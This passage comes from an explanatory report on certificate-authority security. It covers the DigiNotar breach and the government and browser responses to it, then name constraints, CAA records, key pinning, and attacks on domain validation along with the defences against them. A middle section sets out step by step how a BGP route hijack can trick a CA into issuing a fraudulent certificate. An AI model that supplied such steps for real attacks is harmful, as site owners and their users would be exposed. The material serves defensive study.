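A press summary, *Dutch government websites safety not guaranteed* (2011), repeated a radio report that DigiNotar had known of the problem since 19 June. That date is probably a month too early, since Fox-IT dates the discovery to 19 July and found no sign that the company knew before then. A routine test that compared new certificates with the company's order records had not been working. When it ran again on 19 July, it found 128 false certificates, which DigiNotar revoked immediately. The company revoked another 129 on 21 July and 75 more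 on 27 July.

DigiNotar's staff found the intruder's message on 20 July. A week later, an outside security firm reported that the intruder had gained administrator's rights on two CA servers. On 28 July, DigiNotar saw that someone in Iran had checked the status of a false certificate. Prins also mentions an internal investigation that included staff of the parent company, VASCO.

DigiNotar did not tell the browser makers or the Dutch state about the break-in, although its contract required it to report serious incidents to Logius, the agency that ran PKIoverheid. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012), a review of the government's conduct by its own audit service, describes this duty. At the end of July, DigiNotar's staff believed they had contained the break-in. They had revoked every false certificate they could find, but they had searched records that the intruder had been able to alter.

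An early warning could have prevented most of the harm, since the mass interception began 16 days after DigiNotar found the first false certificates. But browser makers would have had to act more drastically than they had with Comodo. A blocklist of known serial numbers would have missed the Google certificate, which was not among the 332 that DigiNotar had found, so they would have had to block the intermediate that signed it or remove DigiNotar altogether. Mozilla had been lenient with Comodo a few months earlier because Comodo had admitted its breach, but this did not persuade DigiNotar to do the same.

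Outside supervision did not make up for DigiNotar's weak security. PricewaterhouseCoopers had certified that DigiNotar's management system met the ETSI standards for issuing certificates, and the latest audit report dated from March 2011, three months before the break-in. Yet Prins found unpatched web servers, no antivirus software on the machines he examined and no secure central logging. He also cited signs, reported by the security company F-Secure, that someone had broken into DigiNotar's website in May 2009.

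The audit may have been accurate, since a company can have a well-documented management system and still run unpatched servers. But Dirkx found that all the government bodies involved relied heavily on the auditor and paid little attention to how thoroughly it had tested the technology. Auditors never came unannounced. OPTA, the telecoms regulator that supervised qualified certificates, usually asked for the yearly audit report around August and had not yet requested the one from March.

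### Removal within a week

Browser makers began to block DigiNotar on 29 August, but at first they spared its government (PKIoverheid) certificates. DigiNotar's commercial certificates led to its own root, while the government ones came from an intermediate under the Dutch state's root. Removing DigiNotar's root therefore left the government certificates working.

The exemption depended on DigiNotar's assurances. On 30 August the company still insisted that the intruder had not compromised its government certificates, and the government told the bodies using them much the same that week. According to Securelist, a security news site, browser makers had therefore blocked only the non-government CA. DigiNotar had also initially reported only a "couple dozen" false certificates.

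On 2 September Fox-IT reported that the intruder had also reached the server for government certificates. It had found two unexplained serial numbers there but no proven false certificate. The government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar the next day, and most browser makers that had not yet rejected all of DigiNotar's certificates now did so. At the start of the week they had spared the government certificates because nobody had shown any to be false. That was still true, but they now required proof that the certificates were genuine, which nobody could provide.

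Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) described the decision as "not a temporary suspension" but a complete removal. It first cited DigiNotar's failure to notify Mozilla, even though some of the false certificates were for Mozilla's own add-ons site. Mozilla had learned of the Google certificate from Google. Mozilla also objected that nobody knew the extent of the breach.

DigiNotar was neither candid nor large, so its removal does not show whether candor or size had saved Comodo. The damaged logs were probably reason enough to remove DigiNotar, because browser makers would have had the same doubt about every certificate even if it had reported the break-in on the first day. They could act so fast because DigiNotar was small. They could hardly have rejected all of Comodo's certificates within a week if Comodo had lost control of its records in the same way.

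### The Dutch state's dependence on DigiNotar

Dutch public bodies needed DigiNotar, though few foreign websites did. PKIoverheid certificates protected services such as citizens' logins and the vehicle and property registers. Dirkx found that the government did not know how many of DigiNotar's certificates each public body held or what they used them for. It had no plan for losing a CA and had not analysed its dependence on browser makers, who could make all of DigiNotar's certificates useless by removing a root.

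The government activated its national crisis organisation at 4 p.m. on 2 September, and the next day it took over DigiNotar's certificate operations with VASCO's agreement. Dirkx calls the takeover a leap in the dark, because the legal basis was unclear and officials did not know what other certificate services the company provided. He still thinks it was right, since it gave ministers reliable information from inside DigiNotar on the same day.

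Officials also persuaded Microsoft to delay an automatic update by a week in the Netherlands, the country most dependent on DigiNotar, so that public bodies could replace their certificates before Windows began to reject them. Dutch users who relied on the update went without its protection for that extra week. The delay was probably reasonable, as the known attack was aimed at Iran.

The authorities did not always agree on how fast to act. The interior ministry wanted an orderly switch to other CAs, but OPTA ended DigiNotar's registration as a provider of qualified certificates at noon on 14 September. Threatpost's *Dutch Regulator Bars DigiNotar From Issuing Qualified Certificates* put the number of such certificates at about 4,200. Dirkx writes that services could no longer use them after that date, and that affected parties, including other public bodies, took OPTA to court. He found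 the decision understandable but thought OPTA could have done more to keep government services running.

DigiNotar's remaining qualified and government certificates were not revoked until 28 September, and most of its other public certificates were not revoked until 1 November. The tax administration kept using its own DigiNotar certificates after that, with extra safeguards. Two machines were so important to its work that Fox-IT could not shut them down to examine them.

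Dirkx found no great damage to the continuity of services and credited both quick work and luck. The bad news came on a Friday, so officials could use the weekend. The justice inspectorate, Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie, judged the crisis organisation effective in its *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis* and gave much of the credit to an operational team that no official plan had provided for. Both reviewers were part of the government they were judging, although Dirkx was blunt about its lack of preparation.

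DigiNotar itself did not survive. It filed for bankruptcy on 19 September, and a court in Haarlem declared it bankrupt the next day.

### Which recommendations the authorities adopted

In *Investigation Diginotar*, the Dutch Safety Board, an independent body that investigates accidents and disasters, examined how public bodies protected their digital communication with citizens. According to the trade publication Computable, the Board's June 2012 report found that some public bodies had inadequate digital security and that their executives were too removed from the problem to manage it.

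The government's reply, Ministerie van BZK's *Reactie op het onderzoeksrapport van de Onderzoeksraad voor de Veiligheid* (2012), accepted most of the Dutch Safety Board's advice. The board had asked for a programme to educate executives, and the interior minister set up a two-year task force. The board had also asked him to make public bodies account for their digital security. He treated this as part of their existing responsibilities and put off legislation until he had seen the task force's results.

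The board's advice on certificates led to more concrete changes. The board wanted OPTA and Logius to check whether CAs actually followed the rules. OPTA received more staff and began to visit every CA at least once a year, sometimes with Logius. From January 2012, PKIoverheid's CAs had to undergo yearly penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. Logius planned to commission these tests itself, to see the weaknesses directly instead of relying on an auditor's conclusion. The tests were probably the most useful reform, because a competent tester could have found DigiNotar's outdated web software and followed the same route as the intruder.

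OPTA wrote to all CAs to encourage them to report break-ins, and the government announced a law that would require essential sectors and public bodies to report serious incidents. ENISA had identified three major problems in the case and proposed remedies. The European Union's regulation on electronic identification and trust services, known as eIDAS, now requires providers to report breaches. National supervisors send ENISA an annual summary of those reports, according to its *Annual Report Trust Services Security Incidents 2024* (2025). The system still depends on providers' willingness to report breaches that nobody else has noticed, and DigiNotar had ignored a contractual duty to report breaches.

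## Technical limits on which names an authority can sign for

DigiNotar had no business relationship with Google, yet most browsers accepted its certificate for google.com. Engineers have tried to prevent this in three ways. Name constraints confine a CA to certain domains, CAA records let a domain owner list the CAs it permits, and key pinning makes a browser accept only certain keys for a site.

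### Name constraints

A name constraint is a field in a CA's certificate that lists the domains the CA may sign for. The CA that issues the certificate writes the field, and the browser enforces it. Suppose a root CA gives a French intermediate CA a certificate limited to names ending in .fr. An intruder then uses the intermediate to sign a certificate for a .com site, and the browser receives this chain:

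1. Root certificate: in the root store, with no limit on names.
2. Intermediate certificate: signed by the root, permitted names .fr only.
3. Website certificate: signed by the intermediate, for www.example.com.

Both signatures are valid, so the browser would accept the chain without the constraint. The constraint makes the browser check www.example.com against the permitted ending, .fr, and refuse to connect. *Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?* (2022) describes this error as a hint of "suspicious activity at the authority level". The intruder could still impersonate any site under .fr.

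A browser vendor can also impose a limit in its own code. This is useful for roots because they last for many years and nobody can edit them after signing. After the French agency ANSSI's failure in 2013, Mozilla, like Google, restricted the agency's root to .fr and 12 endings for French overseas territories. Mozilla later removed the root in Firefox 51.

Kamu SM, a Turkish government CA, had a limit from the start. Wilson asked Mozilla's developers to admit its root for only nine Turkish domain endings, including gov.tr and edu.tr. Mozilla's *CA/Additional Trust Changes* now lists the limit as all of .tr, including com.tr, where Turkish businesses register. Such a limit protects foreigners better than citizens, because a government that misused its CA could still impersonate a local newspaper's website.

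Constraints work only if the software that checks certificates enforces them, and for years much of it did not. Palmer (2011), in *Name constraints*, called them "a reasonable idea that hasn't panned out in practice". *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (2019) cites a study in which Firefox was the only major browser that checked them.

Netflix wanted to create a constrained CA for internal use and built a set of tests, BetterTLS, to find out whether browsers and other programs would enforce the constraint. A certificate can name its site in two places, an older field and a newer one. A common fault was that some programs checked only the newer field against the constraint but still accepted a site's name from the older one, so a constrained CA could get around the constraint by putting a name there. Other programs wrongly rejected valid certificates.

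Support has improved since then. The Go programming language's developers (2025) now run Netflix's tests on their certificate code. Chrome on Linux used to ignore constraints in user-installed roots, but robalexdev reported that the next release would enforce them.

Commercial CAs remain unconstrained mainly because they sell to customers everywhere. *CAge* (Kasten, Wustrow and Halderman, 2013) found that 18 of the 20 largest CA certificates had signed for sites under more than 100 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .uk). Limiting a CA to those endings would exclude very little, and .com alone contains many of the sites an attacker would most want to impersonate.

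CAs could still sell constrained intermediates to companies that need many certificates for their own domains. *A survey and analysis of TLS interception mechanisms and motivations* (2020) attributes the rarity of such intermediates to poor browser support and weak business incentives for CAs. The customer would also have to run part of a CA, including a revocation service.

### Inferring each authority's normal range

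Small CAs are easier to limit to certain domains. Kasten and colleagues used a scan of the whole internet from about October 2011, which showed 1,207 CAs able to sign for any domain. About two-thirds had signed for sites under at most one top-level domain, and 787 had never signed for a .com site. More than 200 German universities and research institutes controlled a trusted CA, as did Ford and Disney.

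CAge proposed that browsers use such scans to infer the range of names each CA normally signs for, and enforce that range without asking the CA. In the simplest version, the browser would accept a CA's certificate for a .com site only if that CA had signed for .com before, and would otherwise warn the user.

Kasten and colleagues estimated the benefit by counting the existing sites that each CA could impersonate and adding up the counts. At the time, every CA could impersonate every site. Under CAge, a CA that had signed only for .com could impersonate only the roughly 1.3 million .com sites. The total fell by 75%, or by 89% if browsers accepted a CA for an ending only after it had signed for more than 25 sites there. Most of the reduction comes from small CAs because the measure treats all CAs as equally likely to fail, while 20 large CAs had signed over 80% of valid certificates.

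CAge would have caught the false Google certificate from the 2011 DigiNotar attack, because the intermediate that signed it had signed for no .com sites in data collected a year earlier. It would not have caught the false certificates from the Comodo attack that same year, because the Comodo CA that signed them had already signed for more than 25,000 .com sites.

The inferred ranges were also fairly stable. Six months after the first scan, 99.84% of new certificates fitted the simple rule. The 1,506 exceptions came to about eight a day, few enough for a browser maker to check by hand. Kasten and colleagues wanted such a check because an intruder in a CA that had never signed for .com could otherwise buy an ordinary certificate from it for his own .com site, and the browser would then accept that CA for all of .com. A new CA would have no history, so the browser maker would have to ask about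 its plans and set its range.

*F-PKI* (Chuat and Krähenbühl, 2021) proposed a less rigid scheme, in which a browser could rank some CAs as highly trusted for particular names. A domain owner could have one of these CAs certify a list of permitted issuers, and the browser would then reject a certificate from any less trusted CA not on the list. The scheme needs new servers that can give a browser every certificate for a domain, because an attacker could otherwise hide the owner's list.

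### CAA records

A CAA (Certification Authority Authorization) record lets the domain owner set the limit. The owner publishes it in the Domain Name System (DNS), and since September 2017 every CA has had to check it before issuing a certificate. An example from Feisty Duck, with the account's address shortened, looks like this:

`example.com. CAA 0 issue "letsencrypt.org; accounturi=[account 1726001367]; validationmethods=dns-01"`

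The 0 means no special flag is set, and "issue" marks this as a rule about who may issue certificates. The rest allows only Let's Encrypt to issue them, only for one customer account, and only after the applicant passes a check by placing a value in the DNS.

Suppose someone asks DigiCert for a certificate for www.example.com. DigiCert looks for a CAA record at www.example.com, finds none, and then checks example.com. The record there does not name DigiCert, so DigiCert must refuse. If there were no record at any level, any CA could issue the certificate.

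If a record names only Let's Encrypt, an attacker who can deceive Let's Encrypt's domain check, for example with forged DNS answers, can still get a certificate from it. If the record also names the owner's account, the attacker must control that account too. In a test described in *ACME CAA Extensions to Become Mandatory*, Let's Encrypt refused a request from an account that the record did not name.

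Support for account restrictions has been patchy, but it is becoming mandatory. According to Red Sift (2026), Chrome's policy has required CAs that offer ACME, the standard protocol for obtaining certificates automatically, to support them since February 2026. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC098v2* (2026) extends the requirement to all CAs from 15 March 2027. CAs voted for it by 22 to 1, and Apple, Google and Mozilla supported it.

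CAA's main limitation is that only the CA checks the record. A browser could not usefully check it later, because the domain owner may have changed CAs since the certificate was issued. Chuat and Krähenbühl point out that a rogue CA can ignore the record. An intruder like DigiNotar's, who controlled the machines that ordered the signatures, could ignore it too.

Honest CAs and careful domain owners also make mistakes with CAA. *A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)* (Fotouhi Tehrani, Hiesgen and colleagues, 2024) compared 4.6 million certificates, collected from public logs over two weeks in June 2024, with the domains' CAA records, and described four design flaws.

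A typing error can silently change the meaning of a CAA record. Two domains had written "isssue" instead of "issue" before Let's Encrypt's name. CAs ignore tags they do not recognise, so these records left any CA free to issue certificates, although the owners had meant to restrict issuance. Another 1,319 domain names had records in which someone had pasted the flag and the tag into the field for the CA's name. In 811 cases, one entry prohibited all certificates while another permitted them.

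If a domain has no CAA record, a CA looks for one at its parent domains, so a record controlled by someone else may govern the domain. This was true of more than 777,000 names. For 108 of them, the other party's record listed a contact email address, which some CAs accept for domain validation, so that party could have obtained a certificate for a domain it did not control.

The names in CAA records can also be ambiguous. More than 20 CAs that use Sectigo's systems, including eMudhra, accept "sectigo.com" as permission to issue. A domain owner who lists it believing she has chosen one company may therefore have authorised all of them.

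Outsiders still cannot reliably audit the checks. A CA may rely on a record it looked up as much as eight hours earlier, and a certificate may take up to a day to appear in a log. By then the owner may have changed the record, and ordinary DNS answers carry no signature to prove what the CA saw. The study did lead GoDaddy, a large American CA, to confirm two errors in its handling of CAA, one of which had caused mis-issuance.

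Without CAA, an attacker can choose whichever CA has the weakest domain check. A correct record limits the attacker to the CAs the domain owner named, which improves security as long as those CAs are honest. It therefore seems too harsh to call CAA "a toothless security scheme", as Fotouhi Tehrani and colleagues do.

A rule described in Certera's *DNSSEC Validation for SSL Certificates* partly addresses their criticism of unsigned DNS answers. Since March 2026, CAs have had to verify the signatures on DNS answers for domains that use DNSSEC, a system for signing DNS data. This makes a forged CAA answer much harder to pass off, but many domains do not use DNSSEC. CAs also do not have to publish the answers they received, so auditing is no easier.

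### Key pinning

With key pinning, the browser keeps a list of acceptable public keys for a site and rejects any chain that contains none of them. Because the browser enforces the site owner's choice of keys, a compromised CA cannot ignore it.

Google built pins for most of its own sites into Chrome 13 in 2011. According to ImperialViolet's *Public key pinning* (2011), a certificate chain for one of these sites had to include a key belonging to Verisign, Equifax, GeoTrust or Google's own intermediate CA. Chrome stored fingerprints of the keys rather than whole certificates because CAs often reissue a certificate for the same key. It exempted roots that someone had installed on the computer, since employers and antivirus programs use these to inspect traffic.

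Chrome warned the user in Iran because the chain of DigiNotar's false Google certificate contained none of the pinned keys (Schoen and Galperin, 2011). The pins directly protected only Chrome's users, but they helped users of every browser by exposing the attack. Galperin, Schoen and Eckersley noted that the pins covered only Google's own sites, so the same intruder's certificates for other companies could have gone unnoticed.

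A browser cannot carry a hand-made list for the whole web. *Public Key Pinning Extension for HTTP* (Evans, 2014) proposed that each site send its own pins in a header, a line of data that accompanies a web page. Under this scheme, known as HPKP, the browser remembered the pins for as long as the site specified and enforced them on later visits, but the first visit had no protection.

The scheme could fail dangerously in two ways. In one, a shop tells browsers to accept only one key for 60 days and then loses that key. Returning customers cannot reach the shop until the 60 days are over, and a new certificate does not help because it contains a different key. Security researchers called this "HPKP suicide".

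An attacker could also lock visitors out of the shop's site on purpose. If he briefly impersonated the site with a false certificate, he could send visitors a header that pinned his own key, then demand a ransom for that key. Palmer (2017) knew of no case of such hostile pinning, but pointed out in *Intent To Deprecate And Remove* that it threatened even sites that had never used HPKP.

Owners could limit the harm from losing their own key by pinning a CA's key instead, but that pin could fail if the CA replaced an intermediate or a browser built a chain to a different root. Even Yahoo, whose pins were built into Chrome, had to update them when Symantec's certificate business passed to DigiCert. Few owners took the risk, and Palmer cited an August 2016 survey that found HPKP on only 375 of the million most popular sites.

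Chrome deprecated HPKP in version 67, citing low adoption and the dangers of lockout and hostile pinning, and later removed it. In November 2019, Mozilla announced that Firefox would drop it too (Keeler 2019, *intent to unship*).

### Why browsers came to rely on detection

Pinning can stop an attack on the first connection, but only if somebody has correctly listed the acceptable keys in advance. A mistake in the list makes a genuine site unreachable, and its owner may lose customers for weeks. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs, does not require anyone to predict which CA a site will use, and a site owner who misreads a log entry can check it again.

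Logging was also easier to introduce because CAs can submit certificates to the logs for their customers, so a few hundred organisations had to change their systems instead of millions of website owners. Chuat and Krähenbühl drew the same lesson from its success, but they stressed that logging only reveals misconduct after it has happened.

Several people made this objection when Palmer proposed removing HPKP. One commenter said that stopping a false certificate takes time after it appears in a log, because the site's owner must notice it and report it to the CA or the browser maker, and the revocation must then reach users. Another doubted that anyone would watch the logs for a small site. Some wanted browsers to support DANE, in which a site publishes its acceptable keys in signed DNS records. Palmer replied that a mistake with DANE could still make a site unreachable, as with HPKP, and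 that DANE would add the problems of DNSSEC.

The DigiNotar attack suggests that detection can be good enough for a large site. If browsers had already required public logging, they would have rejected the fraudulent Google certificate unless the intruder logged it, and logging it would have given Google more than three weeks to respond before the mass interception began. But a better-prepared attacker would have used the certificate within hours, and if the target had been a small Iranian news site with nobody watching the logs, the log entry might not have helped anyone.

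Browser makers were probably right for most websites, because a protection that owners are afraid to switch on protects very few people. But Google kept prevention for its own sites. Rick Byers, a Chromium developer, said in the 2017 discussion that he was uneasy about keeping the built-in pins while removing the version open to everyone. Ryan Sleevi, another Chromium developer, answered that the header was much riskier, partly because it could harm sites that never used it. Palmer planned to remove the built-in pins too once Chrome required logging for every public certificate.

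Chrome still had a small list of public key pins in 2022, according to *Changes to Chromium's public key pinning implementation* (Stark, 2022). Google can now correct that list without releasing a new version of the browser. If a copy of Chrome receives no updates for ten weeks, it stops enforcing the pins, so an outdated list cannot permanently block the user from a site.

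## Attacks on the check that an applicant controls a domain

A CAA record doesn't help if an attacker deceives a CA that the record permits. Even an honest CA with well-guarded keys relies on the result of its domain check alone, and it makes that check over the same open internet that certificates are meant to secure. In February 2022, thieves exploited this weakness to steal about $1.9 million in cryptocurrency from users of KLAYswap, a Korean trading platform.

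### What each method assumes about the network

With the website method, the applicant puts the CA's random value in a file at a fixed place on the site, and the CA fetches it. The connection is often unencrypted because the site may not have a certificate yet, as Princeton CITP's *Attackers exploit fundamental flaw in the web's security* points out. The CA therefore relies on the DNS to give the site's true address and on the network to deliver its request there.

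With the DNS method, the applicant publishes the value in the domain's DNS records. This is stronger evidence, since anyone who controls those records could redirect the site's visitors anyway. For the same reason, the CA/Browser Forum lets a CA that has checked a domain this way issue certificates for all of that domain's subdomains, while a file on a website proves control of only one name. The CA still has to reach the domain's real DNS servers and receive their answers unaltered.

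Email is the weakest of the common methods. The CA sends the value to an address such as admin@ or postmaster@ at the domain, or to a contact address the owner has listed in the DNS. Until July 2025 it could also use an address from WHOIS, the public registers of domain owners. The CA assumes that any listed address is correct, that its message reaches the right mail server, and that only the domain's administrators can read the mailbox.

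### A routing attack, step by step

The internet consists of many thousands of separately run networks. Each uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses they can reach through it, and the neighbours mostly accept these announcements without checking them. If two announcements overlap, routers prefer the one for the smaller block.

Suppose a bank's website is in a block of 512 addresses, and an attacker controls a network somewhere else in the world.

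1. The attacker announces the half of the block that contains the bank's site. Routers prefer this more specific announcement and send him the bank's traffic.
2. He asks a CA for a certificate that combines the bank's domain name with his own public key, and the CA gives him a random value.
3. The CA requests the file from the bank's address. The request arrives at the attacker's server, which returns the value.
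4. The CA signs the certificate.
5. The attacker withdraws his announcement. The bank's traffic returns to normal, but he now has a valid certificate to use whenever he can intercept a customer's connection.

In 2018, Birge-Lee, Sun and colleagues carried out such attacks on the real internet for their paper *Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP*, targeting domains they had registered for the purpose. The victim server was in Ohio and joined the internet through a network in Los Angeles, while the attacking server was in London and made its BGP announcements in Amsterdam. They obtained certificates from the five largest CAs at the time: Let's Encrypt, GoDaddy, Comodo, Symantec and GlobalSign. None of the five involved a human in the decision or compared results from more than one place.

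The attack in the numbered steps is easy to notice because the bank's site disappears for everyone while it lasts. Birge-Lee and colleagues also tested a less noticeable version that kept the site working. The attacker lists the networks on the genuine route to the victim in his announcement. Networks ignore announcements that already list them, to prevent loops, so those networks keep the genuine route and he can still reach the victim through them. He forwards all the traffic except the CA's request, which he answers himself. The team was able to read the site's encrypted traffic as little as 35 seconds after making the false announcement.

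Researchers took 1.8 million certificates from public logs in 2017 and looked up the sites' address blocks to find out how many sites were exposed. Most networks ignore announcements for blocks of fewer than 256 addresses, so a site in a block of 256 is safe from an attacker who announces a smaller block within it. But 72% of the domains were in larger blocks, and any network in the world could have diverted their traffic this way.

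The other domains were also vulnerable, because an attacker can announce an address block the same size as the victim's. Part of the internet then prefers the attacker's route, and he needs only one CA in that part to get a certificate. Birge-Lee and colleagues estimated his chances with a model of internet routing. For half of the domains, an attacker on a random network had at least a 43% chance of success if he picked one of ten large CAs at random, and at least a 70% chance if he picked the most exposed of the ten. In the model, Let's Encrypt's checks withstood 89% of such attacks and Comodo's only 22%, mainly because Let's Encrypt had more direct links to the largest networks. How careful a CA was had little effect on its exposure.

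### Two thefts in 2022

The KLAYswap thieves targeted developers.kakao.com, where the Korean internet company Kakao hosted a software kit that KLAYswap's pages used, so they did not need to attack KLAYswap's own website. On 3 February 2022 they used a rogue network to announce that they owned the addresses behind Kakao's site, according to The Record's *KLAYswap crypto users lose funds after BGP hijack*. They then requested a certificate for the site from the CA ZeroSSL, passed its check and presented the certificate to KLAYswap's users, whose browsers accepted it.

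The attack lasted two hours, and Internet Society's *KlaySwap* put the loss at about $1.9 million. Public logging could hardly have stopped an attack that short. Only Kakao was likely to be watching for certificates in its name, and Kakao was not losing money.

In August 2022 another thief diverted traffic for Celer Bridge, a service for converting between cryptocurrencies, and took about $235,000 (APNIC, *What can be learned from BGP hijacks targeting cryptocurrency services?*, 2022). These sums are small by the standards of cryptocurrency theft, but the same method would work against a bank or an email provider.

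### Checking from several places

If an attacker is diverting traffic from only part of the internet, a CA can detect the attack by repeating the check from somewhere else. A computer on another continent still reaches the genuine site, which does not contain the random value. Let's Encrypt began deploying these checks after the experiments by Birge-Lee and colleagues. *Experiences Deploying Multi-Vantage-Point Domain Validation at Let's Encrypt*, a later paper by Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues, describes the need to balance the diversity of locations against delays in issuing certificates.

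Google's Chrome team proposed making the practice compulsory, and the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) did so. The ballot cited both cryptocurrency thefts. All 22 CAs that voted supported it, as did Apple, Google, Mozilla and Opera.

Under the rule, the CA makes the check from a primary location and then repeats it from remote ones, all at least 500 kilometres apart. The locations may not share stored DNS answers, because one false answer could then mislead them all. With two to five remote locations, one may fail to confirm the primary result, and with six or more, two may. The Forum phased the rule in over 21 months:

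| From | Remote locations | If too many fail to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2025 | at least 2 | CA may still issue |
| 15 September 2025 | at least 2 | CA must refuse |
| 15 March 2026 | at least 3 | CA must refuse |
| 15 June 2026 | at least 4 | CA must refuse |
| 15 December 2026 | at least 5 | CA must refuse |

Since March 2026, the confirming locations must also span the territories of at least two of the five regional registries that allocate internet addresses.

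For example, a CA in New York that follows the December 2026 rule might have remote locations in Los Angeles, São Paulo, Frankfurt, Johannesburg and Singapore. When the real bank applies for a certificate, the CA finds the random value from New York and from every remote location except Johannesburg, where the connection times out. One failure is within the limit, and the four confirming locations cover several regions, so the CA may issue the certificate.

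If an attacker applies for a certificate in the bank's name and diverts the traffic from New York, Los Angeles, São Paulo and Frankfurt, the checks from Johannesburg and Singapore still reach the bank's real site and don't find the required value. Two of the five remote locations have then failed to confirm control of the domain, one more than the rule allows, so the CA must refuse the certificate even though the attacker has deceived four of its six locations.

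A rough calculation suggests how much this helps. Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of capturing any given location, independently of the others. It deceives a CA that checks from one place half the time. To deceive the CA in the example, the attacker must capture New York and at least four of the five remote locations:

0.5 × (5 + 1)/32 ≈ 0.094

The attacker's chance of success falls from 50% to about 9%. The real reduction is probably smaller, since an attack that succeeds against one location often succeeds against others with similar internet connections. The choice of locations therefore matters as much as their number. Adding a sixth remote location does not increase the number of confirmations required, which stays at four because the rule then allows two failures.

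The experimental evidence is favourable but limited. Birge-Lee and colleagues modified Let's Encrypt's software to check domains from multiple locations and monitor for suspicious routes. They repeated their attacks against it and found the two defences effective. The Chrome Root Program's *Moving Forward, Together* likewise cites tests with real routing attacks. But Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues wrote in *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?* (2023) that little work had measured the protection under real network conditions. Their analysis also included attacks on a domain's DNS servers, which give an attacker additional targets beyond the website.

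Checking from multiple locations does not help against an announcement that diverts traffic everywhere, like the one in the numbered steps. Network operators can block many of these announcements with RPKI, a system of signed records of which network may announce which addresses. The ballot describes RPKI as useful against global attacks but weaker against local ones, so the two defences complement each other. The route monitor, also meant for global attacks, delayed a certificate if the route to the site was new. The attacker then had to keep up the diversion for hours, which gave the victim a chance to notice.

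The rule also leaves gaps when a CA checks control of a domain by email. If the CA takes a contact address from the DNS, the remote locations must find the same address, but they do not confirm that the message reached the right mail server. For guessed addresses such as admin@, the Forum does not require the remote locations to confirm the domain check.

### Signed DNS answers

CAs have had to verify DNSSEC signatures since March 2026. These signatures can protect a domain even when an attacker diverts traffic worldwide, because the attacker can receive the CA's query but cannot sign a false answer.

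To get the full benefit of DNSSEC, a domain's owner must also use a CAA record to restrict CAs to the DNS method. Otherwise an attacker can choose the website method. DNSSEC then guarantees that the CA learns the site's true address, but the attacker can still divert the request that the CA sends there.

Few domain owners benefit so far. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-085v2* (2025), which introduced the duty, described adoption among domains with certificates as "fairly low" and expected most lookups to be unaffected. CAs have to verify the signatures only from the primary location, a point that CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC100* (2026) clarified after some members found the wording confusing. That seems enough to stop a forged answer, since the remote locations can only confirm what the primary one found.

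The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC094v2* (2026) leaves a larger gap by exempting CAs that validate by email from verifying signatures when they look up the domain's mail server. The Forum wanted to spare CAs the work of adapting their mail software for methods it had already decided to abolish. That reason is understandable, but the exemption leaves the weakest methods with the least protection until 2028.

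### When the check itself is faulty

All these defences work only if the CA looks in the right place and draws the right conclusion from what it finds. CAs have got both wrong. WoSign, a Chinese CA, once accepted control of any port on a server as proof of control of the domain, although ordinary users of a shared machine can often open high-numbered ports.

In 2024 researchers discovered by accident that some CAs were still looking up domain owners in an abandoned directory, the old WHOIS server for .mobi. Each top-level domain has its own WHOIS server, and the one for .mobi had moved to a new address some years earlier. The owner of the domain used for the old address let it lapse, apparently in December 2023. watchTowr Labs' *We Spent $20 To Achieve RCE* describes how the team bought that domain while looking for bugs in WHOIS software. On 30 August 2024 the team set up a server there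 that listed watchTowr as the owner of every domain queried. By 4 September, more than 135,000 systems had sent it queries.

Some of the queries came from CAs. When the team began an order for microsoft.mobi at GlobalSign, the CA offered to send its verification message to whois@watchtowr.com. The team stopped there, so GlobalSign issued no false certificate. They also tried Entrust, which was using the correct server. Anyone with $20 could have done the same during the previous eight months. Checking from several locations would not have prevented it, because every location would have consulted the same wrong server.

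*Sources of Domain Contact Information?* (Tyrel, 2024) started a discussion on Mozilla's public list the day the news spread, and participants soon turned against WHOIS as a whole. Common WHOIS programs contained fixed lists of servers that volunteers updated by hand. The official list kept by IANA, which coordinates the internet's top-level names, was the obvious alternative, but the security researcher Hanno Böck found that its servers for 17 top-level domains did not work.

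The Forum acted within two months. From January 2025 CAs had to start every WHOIS lookup from IANA's records, and from 15 July 2025 they could no longer use contact details from WHOIS to validate a domain. A CA may still do so if it is also the company through which the owner registered the domain. ICANN (2025), which oversees the domain name system, also issued a notice in January about rogue WHOIS servers on expired domains.

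In April 2025 SSL.com, an American CA, issued a researcher a certificate for aliyun.com, a site of the Chinese company Alibaba, although he had only an email address there. He had added a DNS record to his own test domain that listed this address as the domain's contact. SSL.com sent a random value to the address, and he returned it. This proved that he controlled the test domain, but SSL.com's system also recorded him as having proved control of aliyun.com. The flaw, which Tenable's *CVE-2025-43918* (2025) describes in general terms, could have exposed any organisation that gives email addresses to staff or customers.

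SSL.com disabled the method, revoked the certificate and searched its records, finding ten more certificates with the same fault, going back to June 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *SSL.com Scrambles to Patch Certificate Issuance Vulnerability*. The bug had therefore gone unnoticed for about ten months. TrackSSL's *Could SSL.com's latest vulnerability lead to browser distrust* adds that the bug had also affected a second email method during part of 2024, and that SSL.com considered the ten certificates, many of them renewals, non-fraudulent.

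SSL.com had broken an existing rule, but the Forum still voted in November 2025 to phase out the remaining email and phone methods. It has advised CAs against them since March 2026 and will ban phone checks in March 2027 and email checks in March 2028. The Chrome Root Program, which worked for the change, argues that these methods show only that the applicant can reach a contact associated with the domain, and that they add the weaknesses of email and phone networks to those of the web.

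A certificate can also name a numerical internet address. Fina, a Croatian CA, issued unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service. Many devices connect to the service by that address, and Microsoft's root store included Fina. The security blog Unmitigated Risk reported that two of the certificates dated from May 2025 and were still valid on 3 September, when the case was becoming public. The public logs also contained earlier ones from Fina, so the problem had lasted more than three months.

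Cloudflare monitors those logs with its own system, but according to the blog there was no sign that it had reacted. This is a serious argument against relying on detection, since few website owners are better equipped to notice a false certificate. The Baseline Requirements already obliged CAs to verify that applicants control every address they certify. The Forum's votes in November 2025 will also end three older methods of checking numerical addresses by March 2027, but removing those methods will not stop a CA from failing to apply the ones that remain.

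### Keeping the evidence

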